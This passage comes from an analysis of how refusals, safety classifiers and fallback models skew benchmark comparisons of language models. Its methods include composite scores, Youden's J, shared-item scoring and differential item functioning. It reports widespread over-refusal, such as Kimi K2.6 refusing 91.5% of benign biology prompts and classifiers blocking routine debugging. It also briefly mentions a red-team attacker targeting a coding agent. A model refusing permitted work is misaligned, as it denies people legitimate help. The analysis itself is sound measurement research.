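The main argument for composite scores is that they describe the product. Someone who asks Fable 5 a chemistry question in Anthropic's app will often get an answer from Opus 4.8, so scoring the refusal as zero would misrepresent that person's experience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* makes a similar point by asking how much of a model's capability its users receive.

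However, Fable is more than one product. A programmer who hasn't turned on the fallback gets a refusal for the same question, so 55.56% describes Fable 5's performance on GPQA Diamond for that programmer better than 93.18% does. Anyone reporting a composite score needs to say which users it describes.

The argument for separate scores is stronger when people want to learn about the model itself. If the classifiers block nearly every biology question, a composite biology score reported for Fable mostly measures Opus 4.8. It would be almost useless for deciding whether Fable has dangerous knowledge of biology, and it could suggest that a new model has made no progress when nobody has tested it.

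A composite score can also change while the tested model stays the same. Anthropic now sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which might raise the composite on a biology test without any change to Fable. Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5's score on Humanity's Last Exam as 53% in June and 55.5% in September, and didn't explain the difference in its September post. Changes to the classifiers can also affect the score. Mercor, which tests models on professional work, found that Fable 5's coding score dropped to 54.8% when Anthropic re-released it with added safeguards.

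*Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That is nearly true for outside testers in biology and cybersecurity, but too strong in general. Fable 5 answered 91% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and Artificial Analysis's results show that it did better than Opus 4.8 on those questions.

Publishing both scores, as Vals AI does, lets readers choose. Adding the number of items that changed hands makes the scores much more informative. On SRE Bench, where Fable 5.1's two scores were 22.90% and 10.69%, Vals AI reports that 195 of 262 tasks involved a fallback. From these figures, readers can work out the rest:

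| Tasks | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 67 that Fable 5.1 completed alone | 28 | 41.8% |
| 195 that involved a fallback | 32 | 16.4% |
| All 262 | 60 | 22.9% |

Fable 5.1's pass rate on the tasks it completed alone was nearly four times its score when refusals counted as failures. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, only 23 of 267 tasks involved a fallback. By the same calculation, the pass rate there was 86.5% on the tasks Fable completed alone and 69.6% on the tasks with a fallback, and the composite score was 85.02%.

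The SRE Bench figures don't show whether the two groups' pass rates differ because the fallback models are weaker or because the classifiers flagged harder tasks. Evaluators could find out by running the fallback models alone on all 262 tasks. If those models also passed about 42% of the 67 tasks Fable answered, Fable's high pass rate would mostly be due to easier tasks. If they passed only 16% of them, as they did with the tasks they took over, Fable would have a real advantage.

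## When can models that refuse at different rates be compared?

The fairest way to compare models that refuse at different rates is usually to score them only on the items both answered. This works only if there are enough such items, and there may not be, because refusal rates can differ enormously.

### How large are the differences?

In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues ran 19 models on RefusalBench, their set of 141 biology prompts. Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.1% of the time, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6%.

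The prompts form 47 matched sets of three, and each set requests the same protein-design work on three different targets. The benign prompt names an ordinary human protein, the borderline prompt names a protein from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use prompt names a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. Because the task stays the same, a difference in refusals within a set probably comes from the target. Each model received every prompt five times, and panels of other language models classified the responses.

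Models refused even benign prompts at very different rates. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and GPT-5.5 57.9%, while 13 of the 19 models refused 6% of the time or less. On a capability test made of such prompts, Opus 4.7 would refuse most questions and Mistral Large 3 almost none.

Other sets of prompts produce smaller gaps. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, almost every model answered almost every benign biology question in its test, and the lowest score was 75%. The questions that cautious models refused were mostly close to dangerous topics. But LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports refusal rates from 7% to 74% on 61 routine research tasks for agents. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's refusal rate on one biology benchmark applies to another.

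### Which prompts does a model refuse?

Two models with the same refusal rate may refuse very different prompts. To measure this, Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

J is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate.

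| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but refused benign and dual-use prompts at nearly the same rate. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh on refusals and first on J. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, but Opus 4.7 has a lower J because it refused far more benign ones.

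J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable because these prompts describe legitimate research. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which might be useful for a treatment. A high J shows that a model's refusals match the benchmark's risk categories, but not that each refusal was justified.

The result also depends on which dangerous prompts the evaluator uses. Weidener and colleagues calculated a second version of J with 15 openly harmful prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all of them, so its J rises from 0.13 in the first version to 0.92 in the second. They mainly use the first version in the paper but use the second on their public leaderboard, so readers may find two very different values for the same model.

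J roughly indicates which answers will be missing from a capability comparison. Grok 4.20 answered nearly all the benign prompts, so an evaluator could compare it on ordinary protein design with a model that never refuses. A comparison on toxins and controlled pathogens would be much weaker, because Grok answered few of those prompts.

### Answers that count as compliance

A low refusal rate doesn't guarantee full answers. On the dual-use prompts, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both complied fully 16.2% of the time, although Grok refused 81.7% of the time and Gemini only 17.0%. Gemini partially complied another 64.3% of the time.

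Weidener and colleagues found this pattern in nine of the 18 frontier models. These nine refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly complied with at least 10%. The researchers didn't assess how useful the partial answers were, but say they could range from a complete method with a disclaimer to a change of subject. In a capability test, a scorer might mark many of these answers wrong, and the refusal rate wouldn't show that the model had withheld information.

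Comparisons also depend on how a refusal is defined. The figures above count direct refusals and indirect ones, in which the model deflects or answers a different question. The paper's methods section instead defines its main measure as direct refusals plus empty or off-topic responses. By that definition, Gemini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts would be 9.0%, about half the published figure.

### The model or the access path?

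Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others, after adjusting for task and risk category. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 6 to 78) because it rests on 18 models.

They attribute the effect to the access path, which includes the model's training and any filters between the user and the model. This is partly because 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same recorded cause, "safety policy", and partly because changing the standing instructions had little effect on these models' refusal rates.

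The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the researchers automatically gave that label to responses that a content filter had stopped. The filter stops are better evidence. They accounted for all of the refusals from Anthropic's models on the 15 openly harmful prompts, and most of their refusals in the follow-up test of standing instructions.

The study didn't run the same models without filters, so it can't show how many of these prompts the models would have refused anyway. Its results compare the services companies offer and are a poor guide to how the underlying models would compare with the filters off.

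### Comparing models on shared items

Model A, from the earlier example, refused 20 of 100 items and got 72 of the other 80 right. Model B answered everything and got 78 right. The overall scores don't show how B did on the items A refused, but B's individual answers do:

| Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 that both answered | 72 right (90%) | 70 right (87.5%) |
| The 20 that A refused | No answers | 8 right (40%) |

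A leads by two items on the shared set. The shared items were easier, at least for B, which got 87.5% of them right and 40% of the others. A would therefore probably have scored below 90% on the whole test.

The lead on the whole test would be

A's lead = 0.8 × (90% − 87.5%) + 0.2 × (A's accuracy on the refused items − 40%).

The first part is 2 points, which is the lead A would have had overall (80% to 78%) if it had matched B's 40% on the refused items. A needed 30% on those items to tie.

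Item response theory offers a way to estimate how many of the refused items A would have answered correctly. In its simplest form, one model's odds of success are the same multiple of another's on every item. On the shared items, A got 72 right and 8 wrong, for odds of 9, and B got 70 right and 10 wrong, for odds of 7, so A's odds were about 1.29 times B's. On the items A refused, B got 8 right and 12 wrong, for odds of 0.67. Multiplying by 1.29 gives A odds of 0.86, which is an accuracy of 46%, or about 9 of the 20 items. A would then score about 81% on the whole test.

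That estimate assumes that A's advantage carries over to the items it refused, which may not be true. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares two large models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, on *BBH*, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but one was better at putting adjectives in order and the other was better at logical deduction. If either model had refused all the items of one kind, the shared items would have favoured whichever model was better at the other kind.

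A's lead is also too small to be reliable. Even if A got everything right that B did, plus two more items, two equally good models that differed on only two items would show a split that uneven half the time.

### When too few items remain

The set of questions that both models answer can be much less varied than the original test. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small informal study, sent 15 questions from each of eight subjects in the MMLU benchmark to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus answered all 120, but Fable's classifiers blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine.

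That leaves 77 shared questions. Sixty of these are on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security, where the classifiers blocked nothing. Those four subjects made up half of the original test but 78% of the shared set. No high-school biology questions remain, so this method can't compare the two models on that subject.

The problem is worse when both models refuse. If their refusal rates are r₁ and r₂, the share of items that both answer is at most 1 minus the larger rate, and may be as low as 1 − r₁ − r₂, or zero if that is negative. On RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 75.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 refused 65.8%, so both could have answered at most about 25% of the prompts. If their refusals were independent, both would have answered about 9%, or 12 prompts.

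Models can also differ widely in what they refuse. GPT-5.5 refused 97% of requests to write bioinformatics scripts, whereas Opus 4.5 refused fewer than half of them but was stricter about protein design.

If a comparison uses only the items that every model answered, the shared set shrinks as more models are added, and a single model that refuses every question in a subject removes that subject for all of them. Comparing models in pairs keeps more items, but the set of questions then differs slightly from pair to pair. As a result, model A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A.

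### Differential item functioning

In exam design, an item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if two groups of equal ability have different chances of getting it right. For example, a mathematics question about cricket might be harder for students who have never seen the game than for students who have, even if both groups are equally good at mathematics.

Testing for differential item functioning (DIF) requires comparing test takers of the same ability across groups, because a difference in average scores may only mean that one group knows more.

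Refusals can produce DIF when evaluators score them as failures. If a model refuses an item with probability r, its chance of success becomes

P(success) = (1 − r) × σ(a(θ − b)),

where the second part is the ordinary formula for a model of ability θ on an item of difficulty b. Suppose that two equally able models would each get a virology item right half the time, but one refuses it 90% of the time. Their success rates are 50% and 5%. With a = 1, a statistician who didn't know about the refusals would conclude that the item was 2.9 units harder for the cautious model.

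Refusals can also make ordinary items look unfair. Suppose a cautious model would get 80% right in each subject on a test of 50 physics and 50 biology items, but refuses 20 of the biology items. It gets 40 physics and 24 biology items right, or 64 in total. If the statistician matches models by total score, its match will be a weaker model that gets about 64% right in both subjects. The cautious model does much better in physics than its match, so the physics items seem to favour it.

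Models that refuse at different rates can be compared by matching them on items that neither refuses, called anchor items. With physics as the anchor, the two 80% models match, and they differ in biology, where the refusals are.

### Applications to language models

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for DIF in HarmBench, a test that models pass by refusing harmful requests, so the "ability" it measures is a tendency to refuse. They sorted models into three bands by this tendency, then compared OpenAI's models (21 in total) with Anthropic's (11) within each band. Of the 398 items, 13 worked differently for the two developers' models.

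The researchers then measured the tendency separately for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. Only one of the 13 flags remained, apparently because the overall score had mixed several kinds of behaviour. For instance, whether a model reproduces a copyrighted passage depends largely on whether it has memorised the passage.

However, the separate measurements come from the same items that the researchers were checking, so some real differences between developers may not have shown up. The sample is also very small, with eleven models in three bands, and models from the same developer are too similar to count as independent test takers.

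Stewart and colleagues also compared closed models with open ones. Closed models passed 78% of the items on average and open models passed 51%, but no item showed DIF. The gap was consistent with the closed models' greater overall tendency to refuse.

DIF can be common in capability tests as well. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated benchmark items with their English versions. On average across languages, 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a mathematics test, and 31.8% of those in MMLU showed significant DIF. Across both tests, the average change was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. Translation changes an item more than most fallback prompts do, but the result is a reason not to assume that a reworded item is equally difficult.

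Neither study isolates the effect of refusals on a capability test. An evaluator with results from enough models could do so by running the DIF analysis twice, first counting refusals as failures and then leaving out refused items. Refusals are the likely cause if an item shows DIF only in the first run, but if it shows DIF in both, the groups probably differ in something else, such as their training data.

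### One model name, several systems

A comparison can mislead even when both models answer every item, because evaluators using the same model name may be testing different systems. Amazon Web Services warns customers that Claude Fable 5 has "materially higher" refusal rates than earlier Claude models. What happens after a refusal depends on how the customer accesses the model.

In June 2026, Anthropic offered its server-side fallback through its own API and Claude Platform on AWS, but not through every cloud provider. By November, Anthropic listed the fallback as available through its own API and a Google Cloud service that it manages. Elsewhere, evaluators have to set up a fallback in their own code.

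Smaller settings can also change what a score measures. Anthropic's documentation describes several:

| Setting or condition | Possible effect on the test |
|---|---|
| The prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning | A classifier may block the request as an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category. |
| The output arrives as a stream | If a classifier stops Fable partway through, the fallback model continues from Fable's text. Without streaming, it starts again. |
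| The fallback model has too much traffic | The harness receives the refusal instead of an answer. |
| The evaluator repeats an item within about an hour | The request may go directly to the fallback model without reaching Fable. |

Many evaluators ask models to show their reasoning before answering, and this request could easily affect a benchmark's refusal rate. Two harnesses could send the same mathematics questions and get different refusal rates because only one has a reasoning field in its answer format.

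Tests that collect several answers per item could be distorted, because an evaluator might think that five attempts came from Fable when Fable had received only the first.

In extreme cases, the named model contributes very little to the result. paddo cites a test from Anthropic's system card in which an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan tried to mislead a coding agent. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, so comparing that result with one from another company's model would mostly compare Opus 4.8 with that model.

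### What changed when Fable 5 returned?

A model's classifiers can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended it three days later because of US export controls. The model returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks a technique Amazon researchers had used to make the model find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

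On BridgeBench, a coding benchmark from BridgeMind, Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 before the suspension to 25.9 afterwards. Some users thought Anthropic had made the model itself worse, but paddo says the rerun showed that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

A benchmark score can put limits on what the classifier must have done. If the debugging score is an average of task scores from 0 to 100, no task can lose more than 100 points, so at least 60% of the tasks must have scored lower than before. The score still can't show that the weights were the same.

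Running Opus 4.8 alone on those tasks would help test the explanation. If it also scored around 26, handing over nearly all the tasks could explain the drop. If it scored 70, the handoffs could hardly be the main cause, and it would be more likely that blocked requests had ended in errors and scored zero.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* provides a useful check with different tasks. The drop to 54.8% mentioned earlier was on its software benchmark, APEX-SWE. It was a loss of roughly 10 points, almost all of it in debugging from system logs and similar data:

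| Mercor test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, debugging from system data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-SWE, integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| APEX-Agents, professional services | 43.6% | 43.3% |

A generally weaker model would probably have done worse on all three. The concentrated loss fits Anthropic's warning about debugging and supports the classifier explanation, though Mercor doesn't say how many tasks Opus took over.

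Mercor's results also suggest that the BridgeBench drop isn't typical. Fable 5 lost 60 points on one debugging test and 19 on another, but its score on professional tasks barely changed, and it stayed 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on APEX-SWE. July scores from either debugging test can be used to compare Fable 5 with a competitor only with caution, and June and July results can't reliably be mixed.

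The same problem affects comparisons between versions. According to paddo, Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before, and that its biology safeguards trigger 85% less often on harmless questions. A higher score for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 may therefore come from better weights, looser classifiers or both.

### What should evaluators report?

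An evaluator can make a comparison much easier to interpret by publishing seven things. The last column shows what this might look like for model A.

| What to report | Reason | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration and access path | One name can refer to a model with or without classifiers, or with a fallback model. | Public API, classifiers on, fallback off for the main run |
| Date | Developers can change classifiers without changing the model's name. | 3 November 2026 |
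| Refusal rate by subject | An overall rate can hide a subject in which the model answered almost nothing. | Physics 0 of 50, biology 20 of 50 |
| Retries and fallback wording | Each retry gives the model another chance to answer, and new wording can change the task. | No retries, original wording only |
| Score under each rule | A customer and a safety agency need different scores. | 72% with refusals as failures, 90% with refusals dropped, 82% with a substitute |
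| Shared-item score | Both models face the same questions, so neither gains by refusing the hard ones. | A 72 and B 70, out of 80 |
| Worst-case bounds | Readers can see whether the refused items could change the ranking. | 72% to 92% |

Refusal rates should come with counts and a definition of refusal. In the MMLU study, for example, Fable's classifiers blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, but a true block rate of up to about 18% could plausibly produce that result. Classifier blocks should be counted separately from refusals written by the model, since a developer can remove the blocks without retraining the model.

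Ideally, evaluators would also publish whether each item was answered correctly, answered incorrectly, refused, blocked, or answered by a fallback model. Anyone could then calculate the shared-item score for any pair of models, including models released later. Stewart and colleagues could search for DIF only because the maintainers of HELM Safety, the collection of tests they used, publish results for each item. Evaluators who need to keep their questions secret can identify each question by number and publish the outcomes without the text.
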